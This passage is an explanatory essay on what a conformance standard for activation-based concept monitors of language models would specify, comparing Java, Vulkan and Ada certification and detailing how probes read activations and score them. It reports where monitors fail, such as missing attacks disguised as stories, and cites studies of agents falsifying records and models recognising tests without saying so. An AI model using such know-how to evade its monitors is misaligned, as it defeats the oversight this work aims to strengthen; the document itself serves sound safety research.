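# What a conformance standard for model concept monitors would have to specify

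## Concept monitors and why their scores do not compare

A concept monitor reads a language model's internal activity as the model processes text and converts that activity into a score for a named concept, such as harmful intent, deception or high stakes. When the score reaches a set level, the monitor raises a flag. The company running the model can then block the response, send the conversation to a slower and more careful check, or ask a person to look at it. AI companies and academic groups build these monitors in different ways and test them on different material, so the same score from two monitors may not mean the same thing. A conformance standard would be a written specification with prescribed tests that an outsider could use to check a monitor.

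Most oversight of language models still relies on what the models write, including the reasoning many of them write before answering. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants oversight that does not rely only on this text. As models improve, they do more of their problem solving internally, without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A tool that reads a model's internals does not depend on the model writing its reasoning down.

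### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The model's layers then run in sequence, each computing an update for every token and adding it to that token's running vector, called the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the smallest such addition, in which a single neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires, to the residual stream.

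An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. A tool that reads only one residual-stream activation per layer and token still collects 40,000 of them when a 40-layer model processes a 1,000-token prompt. Each may hold thousands of numbers, so no person can read them directly.

The commonest tool for reading them is a linear probe, a small classifier with the formula

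s = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·x multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. For a toy activation of three numbers, x = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.6, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.5. Many probes then apply the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and turns 0.5 into about 0.62. If the threshold is 0.6, the monitor flags this activation. The output can be read as a probability only if the cases in use resemble the cases in training.

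Developers obtain w and b from labelled examples. One method, logistic regression, finds the values that best separate the examples with the concept from those without it. A simpler method sets w to the difference between the average activations of the two groups. With either method, w reflects whatever separated the two groups of examples, which may be the concept or a habit of phrasing that happened to go with it.

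A probe of this kind gives a score for each token, while the operator needs one verdict for a whole prompt. Combining the token scores is known as pooling, and the rule matters a great deal. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe several rules. Suppose that a probe scores five tokens in a row at 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0:

- The mean of the scores is 0.8.
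- The maximum is 4.
- An exponential moving average, in which each new value is half the current score and half the previous average, peaks at 2.
- The score of the last token alone is 0.

With a threshold of 1, two of these rules raise a flag and two do not, although the model, the text and the weights are identical.

Some monitors read features from a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, in the hope that single features correspond to recognisable ideas. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained one at OpenAI with a dictionary of about half a million features, of which about 64 are active for any token. They found that probes on these features outperformed probes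 on raw activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) found the reverse when monitoring how AI agents use tools. Raw probes did better on every predictive measure, on both models in the comparison, and the paper's argument for sparse features was that they are easier to inspect. The two studies used different models, tasks and data, so their results don't show which method is better in general.

Other tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The pair scores better in training when the rebuilt vector is closer to the original. Because the output is text, a monitor of this type also needs a person or a classifier to decide whether the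 text indicates the concept. Single neurons can also serve as detectors without any training. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### What the usual metrics measure

Suppose a monitor scores four deceptive texts at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest texts at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three of the four deceptive texts (a true-positive rate of 75%) and one of the five honest texts (a false-positive rate of 20%). Together, these two rates are the monitor's operating point. Raising the threshold to 0.75 moves the operating point to 50% and 0%.

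AUROC, the most often reported figure, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. In the example, the deceptive text scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, two monitors can have the same AUROC even if a score of 0.6 is routine on one and alarming on the other.

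A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the threshold an operator would use. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using AI agents, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. When its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless exchanges a day would produce 10,000 false alarms a day, more than most review teams could read.

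### Monitors in production

Google and Anthropic both run monitors of this kind on real traffic. Kramár and colleagues developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes read activations from one layer in the middle of the model. They add very little computation because Gemini already computes those activations to answer the user.

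*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system built at Anthropic to guard against attempts to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a shadow deployment, where it ran on live traffic but could not act. An earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38%. Lindsey adds that Anthropic is starting to base other production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Tillman and Mossing's research at OpenAI used a snapshot of ChatGPT and does not describe a production system.

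### Two reports of 0.97

Two laboratories could each announce a deception monitor with a score of 0.97. The table shows how the work behind the two scores might differ.

| What may differ | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A small open model | A large reasoning model |
| Layer | Layer 14 | Layers 20 and 40 joined together |
| Token position | Last token of the prompt | Every token of the response |
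| Pooling | None | Highest average over ten tokens |
| Training data | Paired honest and deceptive instructions | Records of agents at work |
| Labels | Argues for a wrong answer, by answer key | Falsifies a record, as judged by another model |
| Test set | Half deceptive, half honest | Mostly ordinary traffic |
| Metric | Accuracy | AUROC |

Most of these rows have counterparts in published work. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) counts arguing for a plausible but wrong answer to a factual question as deception. Its probes performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason, so the choice of model alone can determine whether a probe works. *AgentDecept* uses the same term for a different set of behaviours, namely falsification, concealment and equivocation by agents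 under pressure. The researchers also replayed Gemini's agent runs through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model instead of Gemini. The AUROC of 0.979 therefore describes what GLM computes when it processes a record of Gemini's conduct, and is little direct evidence of what Gemini computed at the time.

A single study can produce many monitors for one concept. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) concerns models that recognise a test without saying so, and it compares ten linear probes for that concept. Four use the difference between average activations on test-like and deployment-like prompts, each with a different set of prompts, one of which is a single pair. The other six were trained on reasoning traces labelled by another AI model, using two fitting methods for each of three target labels. Any of the ten could reasonably be called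 an "evaluation awareness probe".

The source of the labels varies just as much. Tillman and Mossing used passages that experts had labelled by hand for harassment and violence, but they had a language model mark answers against a key for factual errors.

A test set can make a monitor look better than it is. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) points out that studies of probes for strategic deception have reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 without two basic controls. One is a lexical baseline, which measures how well a classifier does from the words alone. The other replaces the probe's weights with a random direction. If deceptive texts in the test set simply use different vocabulary, a word counter might also score 0.97, and without the baseline nobody would know whether the probe had added anything. Results also depend on the kind of case tested. At a single threshold, Google's selected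 probe missed 3% of attacks in very long prompts and 42% of attacks disguised as stories.

The choice of metric alone can make a score misleading. If 3% of the texts in a test set are deceptive, a monitor that never raises a flag has an accuracy of 0.97 and an AUROC of 0.5. Kramár and colleagues compare probes using a weighted error rate instead of either measure, and count false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Those weights suit a service where attacks are rare. An investigator searching a few hundred suspicious transcripts would want different weights, which could change the ranking of the probes.

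### What a standard could settle

A standard could address whether a monitor reads the model correctly, whether it detects the concept, and whether its result can be compared with another monitor's. A monitor can pass on one of these and fail on the others.

Whether a monitor reads the model correctly can be checked by comparing its output with a known correct answer, within a set tolerance, without deciding what deception is. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) specifies that one of its monitors reads layer 14, counted from zero, at the final token of the exact request. Someone who counted from one would read the neighbouring layer and get a plausible vector with no error message. Hardware and number formats may cause smaller differences, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines how stable probes remain when the numerical details of running a model change.

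Detection requires someone to define the concept, label cases and choose the test set. Even a tool that extracts exactly the right vector can respond to the wrong thing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, which suggests that requirements for correct reading could be ready well before requirements for detection.

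Scores from different monitors are also hard to compare because each monitor's scale comes from its own training data. A score of 0.9 may mean different things on two monitors, even if both detect deception well. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* does not rank monitors across its test settings because the rival monitors had different resources in different settings. In one setting they used only the words of the text, while in others they had help from a language model.

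A benchmark alone would not settle these questions, because it is a set of test cases with a scoring rule and does not set a passing score. A specification lists requirements that a product either meets or fails, which may include a minimum benchmark score. A certificate is a formal statement by some body that a particular version of a product has met the specification. Developers can check their own work against a specification for years without anyone issuing certificates.

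We have not yet found a conformance standard for concept monitors in the research literature. The nearest work is *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), which translates the activations of different models into a shared form so that a probe trained once can run unchanged on several of them. It presents a research method and sets no requirements for other people's monitors. Standards bodies such as ISO, IEEE and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publish through their own channels, so one of them may have a relevant document or draft.

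## How software conformance certification works

Companies and governments have certified software against written specifications since at least the 1980s. The schemes for Java, Vulkan and Ada are useful precedents for a monitor standard because they differ on practical questions such as who runs the tests, which exceptions are acceptable and what a company may claim after passing. Java is a programming language and the software that runs its programs. Vulkan is an interface through which programs send work to graphics chips. Ada is a programming language that was used mainly in defence.

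### Java's specification, reference implementation and test kit

Companies and individuals develop Java specifications through the Java Community Process (JCP), which Oracle administers. The JCP (2018) requires every approved specification to come with a reference implementation and a Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK). The specification describes what Java must do. The reference implementation is a working version of it, and the TCK is a set of tests, tools and instructions for checking whether other implementations comply. The JCP's executive committee approved the specification for Java SE 27 in August 2026, with all 18 votes in favour (JCP, *JSR 402 Ballot Results*, 2026). Oracle (2026) lists JDK 27 as the reference implementation and JCK 27 as the TCK.

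Only the specification covers every situation, including those nobody has tested, and a company can build its own version of Java from it. But a written specification may be ambiguous or even impossible to implement without its writers noticing. The reference implementation proves that the specification can be implemented, but it cannot replace the specification, because any working program also behaves in ways that nobody meant to require. The Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK) gives every company the same repeatable check, though only for the requirements that have tests.

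*The JCP and the future of Java* (Curran, 2011) draws the specification, the reference implementation and the test kit as a "compatibility triangle" in which each helps to check the others. Building the reference implementation shows whether the specification is workable, and writing the tests shows whether it is clear. Running the tests on the reference implementation can then expose mistakes in either. If this work uncovers a gap in the specification, the group responsible must correct it, and the Java Community Process (JCP) does not publish a final release until the reference implementation passes the test kit.

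Suppose a specification requires a function to sort a list of people by surname but does not specify the order of people with the same surname. The reference implementation keeps them in their original order. A test that demands this order would fail a product that meets every written requirement. The JCP's *Spec Lead Guide* lets a company challenge such a test because it favours one implementation. A company can also challenge a test that contains a bug or relies on a faulty specification. The leader of the specification decides first, and the company can then appeal to the executive committee, which needs a two-thirds majority to overturn the decision. After a successful appeal, the maintainers have 30 days to correct the test, the specification or the reference implementation.

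A description of a concept monitor can have similar gaps, such as a layer number with no indication of whether the first layer is 0 or 1. Two careful teams could read it differently, and they would probably discover this only when they compared their outputs with those of a reference implementation.

### A Vulkan submission, step by step

Programs usually reach a graphics chip through a driver, which translates Vulkan commands into instructions for the hardware. To certify a driver, a company signs an agreement with the Khronos Group, the industry consortium that publishes Vulkan, and pays a fee. Khronos Group's *Conformance Process* (2024) sets the first-year fee at $95,000 for members and $120,000 for other companies from January 2025. The company then runs the tests itself.

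A company starts by choosing a release of the test suite. Khronos publishes the test code openly and marks each official release with a tag, such as vulkan-cts-1.2.6.0. The first two numbers give the latest version of Vulkan that the tests cover, and the other two give the revision of the tests. Khronos accepts results only from tagged releases, so a reviewer can download the code that the company started from. A company may use an older release until Khronos withdraws it, which requires at least 180 days' notice.

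The company then runs every test on a fixed "must-pass" list. According to the *Vulkan CTS README*, the instructions that come with the suite, the company must use certain settings and may add only those the instructions mention. It can divide the run into as many as 16 parts to save time. The parts may run on different physical devices, but every device must represent the same product.

Tests written for many kinds of hardware often have to be adapted, or ported, to a particular platform. A company seeking Vulkan certification may change the code that connects the tests to its platform if it explains each change. It may also fix a bug in a test, but only with a fix that Khronos has already merged into the shared test code. An older version of the *Vulkan CTS README* allowed bug fixes without this condition. The company may never change a test to work around a limitation or bug in its own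 driver.

Any other change to the tests requires a waiver. The company files a bug report that identifies the release and the affected tests, and cites the report when it describes the change. A Khronos waiver statement identifies a possible bug in the test and the code change that fixes it, but does not excuse a fault in the product. Khronos is more lenient with SYCL, another of its standards, where a company may skip tests that its hardware cannot pass if the working group accepts the reasons. A monitor standard would need to distinguish these two kinds of exception, since a buyer would care much more about a weakness in the monitor than about a mistake in the test suite.

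A conformant driver does not have to pass every test on the list. Khronos also accepts the results "not supported", "quality warning", "compatibility warning" and "waiver". A one-word verdict of "conformant" conceals these differences, so the detailed results matter. The company has to submit:

- the full, unedited logs from every version of the driver that it tested
- a record of the exact state of the test code
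- every change it made to that code
- a conformance statement that names the test release, the product, the processor and the operating system.

Other companies in the programme, along with Khronos members who have signed the test licence, then have 30 days to inspect the submission. They can object to an unsuitable change in the tests, an incorrect report of the results or a claim that covers too many products. If someone objects, the working group appoints at least five reviewers from outside the submitting company. The reviewers try to settle the matter with the company and vote if they can't. The company can ask the Khronos board to make the final decision. If the reviewers neither resolve an objection nor extend the deadline, the submission succeeds.

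A successful submission gives the company the right to use the Vulkan name and logo for the products it covers. Khronos enforces the process through this trademark, since anyone may read the specification and build a driver from it. According to Khronos Group's *Vulkan CTS*, a program can also query a driver for the version of the test suite the driver passed.

The resulting claims are specific. *PanVK is officially Vulkan 1.1 conformant* (Faye-Lund, 2025) reports that one open-source driver passed on one chip, the Arm Mali-G610. Arm submitted the results, which covered 32-bit and 64-bit processors and came from a named release of the driver's code. Khronos lets a company extend a pass to closely related products, such as chips with the same core, if every test that passed before still passes. Java's rules are stricter. According to Foojay's *OpenJDK Terminology*, every build must pass the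 entire test kit, not just a representative build.

The tests check a driver's behavior, regardless of how its developers built it. For example, LunarG passed the Vulkan 1.3 tests with a driver that translates Vulkan commands into commands for Metal, Apple's graphics interface. A monitor standard could likewise give the same tests to a linear probe and to a tool that translates activations into text, provided both produce scores in a common form.

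### What Ada validation assured buyers

The original Ada test suite, the Ada Compiler Validation Capability (ACVC), tested compilers, which turn source code into instructions a computer can run. The American company SofTech began writing the tests around 1980, and the first validation certificates followed in 1985.

The name of each test file identified a section of the Ada language manual. In C45210A, the C marked a test that checked a running program, and 452 referred to section 4.5.2. Letters stood for numbers above nine, so a name beginning CA12 referred to section 10.1.2. The later Ada 95 suite comes with a document that lists its coverage of the manual paragraph by paragraph, according to a post by Brukardt in an Ada newsgroup. With such a list, a vendor whose compiler fails a test can look up the rule behind it, and anyone can find the rules that have no test. None of the published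 probe benchmarks discussed so far maps each test case to a written requirement in this way.

Some of the Ada tests contained illegal code, which a compiler had to reject to pass. Others did not apply to every machine. One compiler for a Gould Model 9050 computer, tested on version 1.6 of the suite, passed 1,811 of the 2,162 tests (about 84%) and failed none. Of the rest, 285 did not apply to it and the organisers had withdrawn 66.

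Buyers of a validated compiler knew that it had passed every applicable test under an official procedure. Under the successor scheme, the vendor also had to declare that the compiler contained no deliberate departure from the Ada standard. Validation did not cover speed or suitability for a buyer's project, because the Ada standard had no requirements for either. It also did not guarantee that the compiler was free of errors. The international standard for these assessments, *Information technology — Programming languages — Ada* (1999), treats a certificate as a statement that the assessment found no evidence of non-conformity.

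A certificate for a concept monitor would have similar limits. It might show that a deception monitor met its specification, but a buyer would still have to find out whether the monitor was fast enough for live traffic and suited to the buyer's own users.

### Vendors and laboratories as testers

Between 1985 and 1993, when Ada was most popular, five official facilities in the United States, Britain, France and Germany validated Ada compilers. Demand fell as defence projects turned away from the language, and several facilities closed or passed on their work. The US office behind the scheme closed in 1998. Vendors still wanted some form of validation, so a new scheme replaced the old one, using the Ada Conformity Assessment Test Suite (ACATS). The 1999 standard lets vendors run the tests themselves, and includes procedures for a witness to watch the tests and for an assessor to evaluate the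 vendor's results.

Java relies on vendors to test their own builds with the Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK). Ubuntu, which distributes its own builds of Java, describes this as a formal self-certification. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Temurin Compliance* project runs the tests on private machines, takes disputes to Oracle and keeps records that outside groups can audit. Oracle restricts access to the kit, so a sceptical customer may not be able to repeat the tests. According to OpenJDK's *Gaining Access to the JCK*, developers can obtain the kit free of charge if they plan to release a compatible version of Java based on the open-source OpenJDK code, or if they take part in OpenJDK development.

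Vulkan's peer review makes self-testing more credible because the reviewers include competitors, who understand the technology and have a commercial reason to look for mistakes. But they review files produced by the company that ran the tests, and these alone cannot prove that the tested driver is the one customers receive. A competitor with doubts can buy the product and run the public tests on it. Outsiders could not do the same for a monitor inside a closed model, because they would have no access to the model's activations.

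A laboratory that runs the tests, or watches the vendor run them, can check what is on the machine. It can also apply the same rules to each vendor without competing against any of them. However, vendors have to give the laboratory access to unreleased products, and the laboratory needs enough customers to stay open, which several of the Ada facilities did not have. Whether the laboratory runs the tests or watches them, it will miss any fault that the test suite misses.

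### Why a pass does not prove conformance

One valid failed test proves that a product does not conform, but passing a test suite does not prove that it conforms if some inputs remain untested. Suppose a specification requires only that a function correctly add any two 32-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, or about 18 billion billion, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A suite of a million tests covers roughly one pair in 18 trillion, so a function that gives the wrong answer for only one untested pair will pass.

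The JCP's guide acknowledges that complete testing is impossible for any nontrivial specification, because real specifications have many interacting requirements. It advises test authors to concentrate on areas where mistakes are likely or would do the most damage, and where companies may be tempted to cheat. It also asks them to estimate the tests' breadth, which is the share of requirements with at least one test, and their depth, which is how thoroughly they examine each requirement. High breadth alone is little evidence of thorough testing, because a single test would give the addition example a breadth of 100%.

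For this reason, the JCP requires a compatible product to implement the whole specification, including any parts the kit does not test. If a customer later finds a violation that the tests missed, the company cannot defend the product by pointing to its test results.

### Where a monitor differs from a compiler

The correct output of a compiler follows from its specification. Anyone with the Ada manual can work out that dividing the whole number 7 by 2 gives 3, so a compiler that produces 4 is wrong. The Ada standard leaves some behaviour to the compiler's developers, within limits it sets.

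No similar calculation shows whether a text is deceptive. If a seller truthfully answers every question about a car but never mentions its faulty brakes, a person has to decide whether this counts as deception, and the answer depends on the definition. The test suite then treats that person's label as the correct output.

Even with perfect labels, a useful monitor will sometimes be wrong. A deception monitor, for example, will miss some deceptive texts and flag some honest ones. Because a single wrong answer does not show that a monitor is faulty, the standard would have to require a minimum rate of correct answers on a sample of texts. The result would apply only to texts that resemble the sample.

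Waivers also become more powerful under such a rule. In the Vulkan suite, waiving one test has no effect on the others. Suppose instead that a monitor must catch at least 90% of deceptive texts, and it catches 88 out of 100. If its developer persuades the certifying body to exclude three of the missed texts as mislabeled, the monitor has caught 88 out of 97, or 90.7%, and passes.

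## A shared format for reading activations and recording scores

Reading activations is the part of a monitor's work most like compiling a program, because there is one correct vector for a given model, text and point in the computation, apart from small rounding differences. Turning that vector into a score involves more choices, but a developer can record them all in a file that other people can run.

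Lan, Oozeer and colleagues argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has no standard system for auditing experiments. They cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct, but that their methods differed too much to compare directly.

### What "layer 20" can mean

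"Layer 20" could refer to the residual stream before or after that layer (also called a block). Which layer the number refers to also depends on whether the count starts at 0 or 1, and on whether the embedding, a token's vector before the first layer runs, counts as a layer.

Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running open models, can return a list called hidden_states. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* defines this list as one entry for the embeddings plus one for the output of each layer. Suppose a model has 40 blocks, numbered 0 to 39. Its list has 41 entries, also numbered from 0:

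- Entry 0 is the embedding, before any block has run.
- Entry 1 is the output of block 0.
- Entry 20 is the output of block 19, which is also the input to block 20.
- Entry 21 is the output of block 20.

A researcher trains a probe on entry 20 and reports that it reads layer 20. A colleague rebuilds the probe with another library and reads the output of block 20, which is entry 21. Both vectors have the same length, so the probe's weights fit either one. The vectors also tend to be similar, because each block adds to the residual stream. The rebuilt probe may do only slightly worse than the original, which makes the mistake hard to find.

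Normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, also causes confusion. Most models normalise the residual stream once more after the last block. In *Last layer hidden state*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, a user got 13 hidden states from GPT-2, which has 12 blocks, and asked whether the last one came before or after this final normalisation. It comes after in Hugging Face's GPT-2 code, so the hidden states returned never include the raw output of the last block.

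One common way to normalise a vector is to divide it by the root mean square of its numbers. The toy activation from the first section, (2, −1, 0.5), has a root mean square of about 1.32, so it becomes (1.51, −0.76, 0.38). The toy probe, with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and constant −0.6, scores the raw vector at 0.5 and the normalised one at 0.23. The sigmoid function converts these scores to 0.62 and 0.56, so a threshold of 0.6 flags only the raw vector.

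Some newer models have several parallel residual streams instead of one. The documentation for FlashInfer, a library of fast routines for running models, describes an operation for models with four. In such a model, "the residual stream after block 20" refers to four vectors for every token, so a monitor's description has to state which one to read or how to combine them.

### The text, the tokens and the arithmetic

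Two teams can agree on the hook point and still feed the model different tokens. Before a chat model processes a message, the serving software wraps it in a chat template, which adds markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. "The last token of the prompt" could mean the last word of the user's message, the marker that closes the user's turn, or the marker that opens the model's reply. The template may also add standing instructions at the start. Because a token's activation depends on the tokens before it, those instructions change the activation of every later token.

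Batching causes a similar problem. Software that processes several texts together often pads the shorter ones with filler tokens so that all are the same length. If the filler comes at the end, a monitor that reads the final position will read filler for every text but the longest. A standard can avoid most of these problems by defining its test inputs as lists of token numbers and giving the exact positions to read.

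Number formats limit how closely two correct readings can agree. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 128 values from 1 up to 2, so it rounds 1.003 to 1. Float32 has about 8 million values in the same range. Saving a bfloat16 activation as float32 does not recover the lost digits.

Limited precision also makes the order of addition matter. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 and then adding another 1 therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. Chips usually add in a more precise format, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. A serving engine, the software that answers many users at once, may group additions differently from a research library, and its grouping may change from one moment to the next.

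### How existing tools name and check their readings

Interpretability libraries have already solved much of the problem of naming activations. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a hook point as a named step that passes its input through unchanged while letting other code read or alter it. The name `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` refers to the residual stream after block 5, and `ln_final.hook_normalized` to the activations after the final normalisation. candle-mi, a separate Rust library, accepts names in the same style and lists the shape and meaning of each one.

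Using the same name for an activation does not guarantee the same values, however. Before version 3, TransformerLens rewrote each architecture in its own code, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could become a bug. Version 3, which Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0*, wraps the Hugging Face model instead. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the old loading method also altered a model's weights by default, while the new one leaves them unchanged unless the user asks for the old behaviour.

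One of these alterations makes the numbers in each residual-stream vector average zero. GPT-2's predictions stay the same because its normalisation steps subtract the average anyway. But the toy activation (2, −1, 0.5), whose average is 0.5, becomes (1.5, −1.5, 0), and the toy probe's score falls from 0.5 to 0.15. Comparing the two versions' predictions would not reveal the change in score. The test pipeline for AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for running models on its own chips, compares a converted model's tokens and logits (the raw scores behind each predicted token) with the original's. A monitor standard would also need to require a comparison of the activations.

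The names can change too. Version 3 of TransformerLens renamed blocks.0.hook_resid_pre to blocks.0.hook_in. The old name still works, but Larson lists its removal as a possible change for version 4. A standard would do better to define and version its own names, and let each library translate them into the names it uses.

NNsight, another widely used library, also works directly on Hugging Face's models but keeps each architecture's own names. The blocks are in transformer.h in GPT-2 and in model.layers in LLaMA. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, presents a thin layer over NNsight that renames both to layers. It also changes GPT-2's attn to self_attn and transformer.ln_f to ln_final. A researcher can then write layers_output[5] for any of more than 50 model variants. When nnterp loads a model, it checks that:

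- the outputs of the model's components have the expected shapes
- attention probabilities, which set how much each token draws on the others, add up to 1
- changing an activation changes the model's output
- skipping layers preserves the causal order of the computation.

These checks let nnterp catch a change in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library on the first day. Until then, the layers of Llama and Qwen models had returned a tuple, a short list whose first item contained the activations for every text in the batch. From version 4.54, they returned the activations directly, so old code that took the first item got the activations for the first text alone. That code could keep running on the wrong data, and Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

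Dumas describes the checks as sanity checks, not formal guarantees. For example, they would not catch the off-by-one mistake described above, because the neighbouring layer's output has the right shape and also passes the other three checks.

Research libraries are often too slow for live traffic, so several newer tools read activations inside vLLM, an open-source serving engine. vLLM-Lens reads the residual stream and can run across many GPUs on models with a trillion parameters. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that is configured through a file. The sample file names an IBM Granite model, lists 41 attention heads by layer and number, and selects only the last token. One demonstration monitors an AI agent by estimating the probability that its next action follows instructions an attacker planted in a tool's output.

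| Tool | Model code it runs | What it can read | Main difficulty for a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3 | Hugging Face | Many named hook points | One name can give different numbers, depending on the weight settings |
| NNsight | Hugging Face | Any component | Names differ between architectures |
| vLLM-Lens | vLLM | Residual stream | Other hook points need extra code |
| vLLM Hook | vLLM | Hidden states, and the queries and keys used in attention | Each model and task needs its own configuration file |

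*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a vLLM-based tool from Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. The tool has 34 standard hook points for architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, including models with several residual streams. The Neuronpedia team compared the tool's outputs on more than 50 models with those of other interpretability engines and Hugging Face's library. They found multiple incorrect outputs in other engines and helped to correct them.

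Lin does not name those engines or give the size of the errors, so the post cannot show how many published results the errors affected. It does show that established tools can return wrong activations without users noticing. The project's repository includes the comparison scripts, so other people can repeat the comparisons. Agreement between tools is weaker evidence when they run the same model code, because they would share any mistake in it.

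### A known-answer test for activations

A published reference value would give every tool the same target. candle-mi already works this way on a small scale. Its developers store outputs from reference programs, along with scripts that regenerate some of them. A standard could publish similar values for a fixed model and test each tool in three steps:

1. The tool converts a text into tokens. The token numbers must match the published list exactly.
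2. The tool runs the model and reads the activation at a named hook point and position. The vector must match the published one within a tolerance.
3. The tool applies a published probe to its own activation. The score must match within a second tolerance.

The first failed step helps locate the fault. A mismatch in the token numbers points to the tokenizer or the chat template. If the tokens match but the vector does not, the tool may be reading the wrong hook point or running altered weights. If only the score is wrong, the fault lies in how the tool applies the probe.

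One way to compare vectors is the relative error, the length of the difference between them divided by the length of the reference:

relative error = ‖a − r‖ / ‖r‖

The relative error is ‖a − r‖ / ‖r‖, where a is the tool's vector, r is the reference, and ‖ ‖ is length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Suppose the reference is (2, −1, 0.5), which has length 2.29. If a tool returns (2.01, −0.99, 0.5), the difference has length 0.014, so the relative error is 0.6%. A tool that reads the neighbouring layer and returns (2.4, −0.7, 0.1) has a relative error of 28%. With a tolerance of 1%, only the first tool passes.

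An error in the vector can change a linear probe's score by at most ‖w‖ × ‖a − r‖, where w is the probe's list of weights. The toy weights have a length of 0.94, so the first tool's score can be wrong by at most about 0.013. Its actual error is 0.011. A standards group could choose the largest acceptable error in a score and calculate the tolerance for the vector from it.

Relative error can be misleadingly low when one number in the vector is much larger than the rest. If the reference is (1000, 2, −1) and a tool returns (1000, 0, 0), the relative error is only 0.2%, even though two of the three numbers are wrong. A probe that relies on those two numbers would give a meaningless score. The third step of the test guards against this if the published probes also give weight to the smaller numbers.

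To choose a tolerance, the group could run the reference case correctly on several chips and serving engines, then repeat it with deliberate mistakes, such as reading a neighbouring layer or omitting a template marker. If the correct runs differed from the reference by up to 0.8% and the smallest difference caused by a mistake was 6%, a tolerance of 2% would separate them. Without an agreed figure, claims of equivalence are hard to compare. For instance, IBM's *vLLM.hook* reports that the plug-in's all-token mode is "numerically equivalent" to vLLM's own extraction method. A standard would have to specify the largest difference that counts as equivalent.

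Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, complicate the choice of tolerance. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network and greatly change its activation. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in half-precision tests of Mixtral, one such model, the error in the final logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002, which it describes as higher than normal. For these models, a standard could require 99% of tokens, instead of all of them, to fall within the tolerance. Compressing, or quantising, a model's weights changes the model, so a quantised model needs new reference values.

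The choice of test cases matters as much as the tolerance. A test with only one text would miss some versions of the Transformers 4.54 bug, because the first text in the batch would also be the only one. Two texts of different lengths in one batch would expose that bug and many padding mistakes. The published cases should also include the first and last blocks, where disagreements over counting and normalisation are most likely to appear.

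### What a monitor file must contain

Once the activation is correct, a tester needs to know how the monitor turns it into a score. Kramár and colleagues describe all the probes in their Gemini research using the same three steps. A probe transforms the activation at each token, converts the result into one or more scores, and aggregates the scores from all tokens into a single number. The simplest linear probe leaves the activation unchanged, computes one score per token, and takes the mean.

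Other designs fit the same sequence. An attention probe first passes each activation through a small neural network. It then computes two numbers for each token, a score sⱼ and an importance aⱼ, and combines them as a weighted average:

pooled score = Σ exp(aⱼ) sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ)

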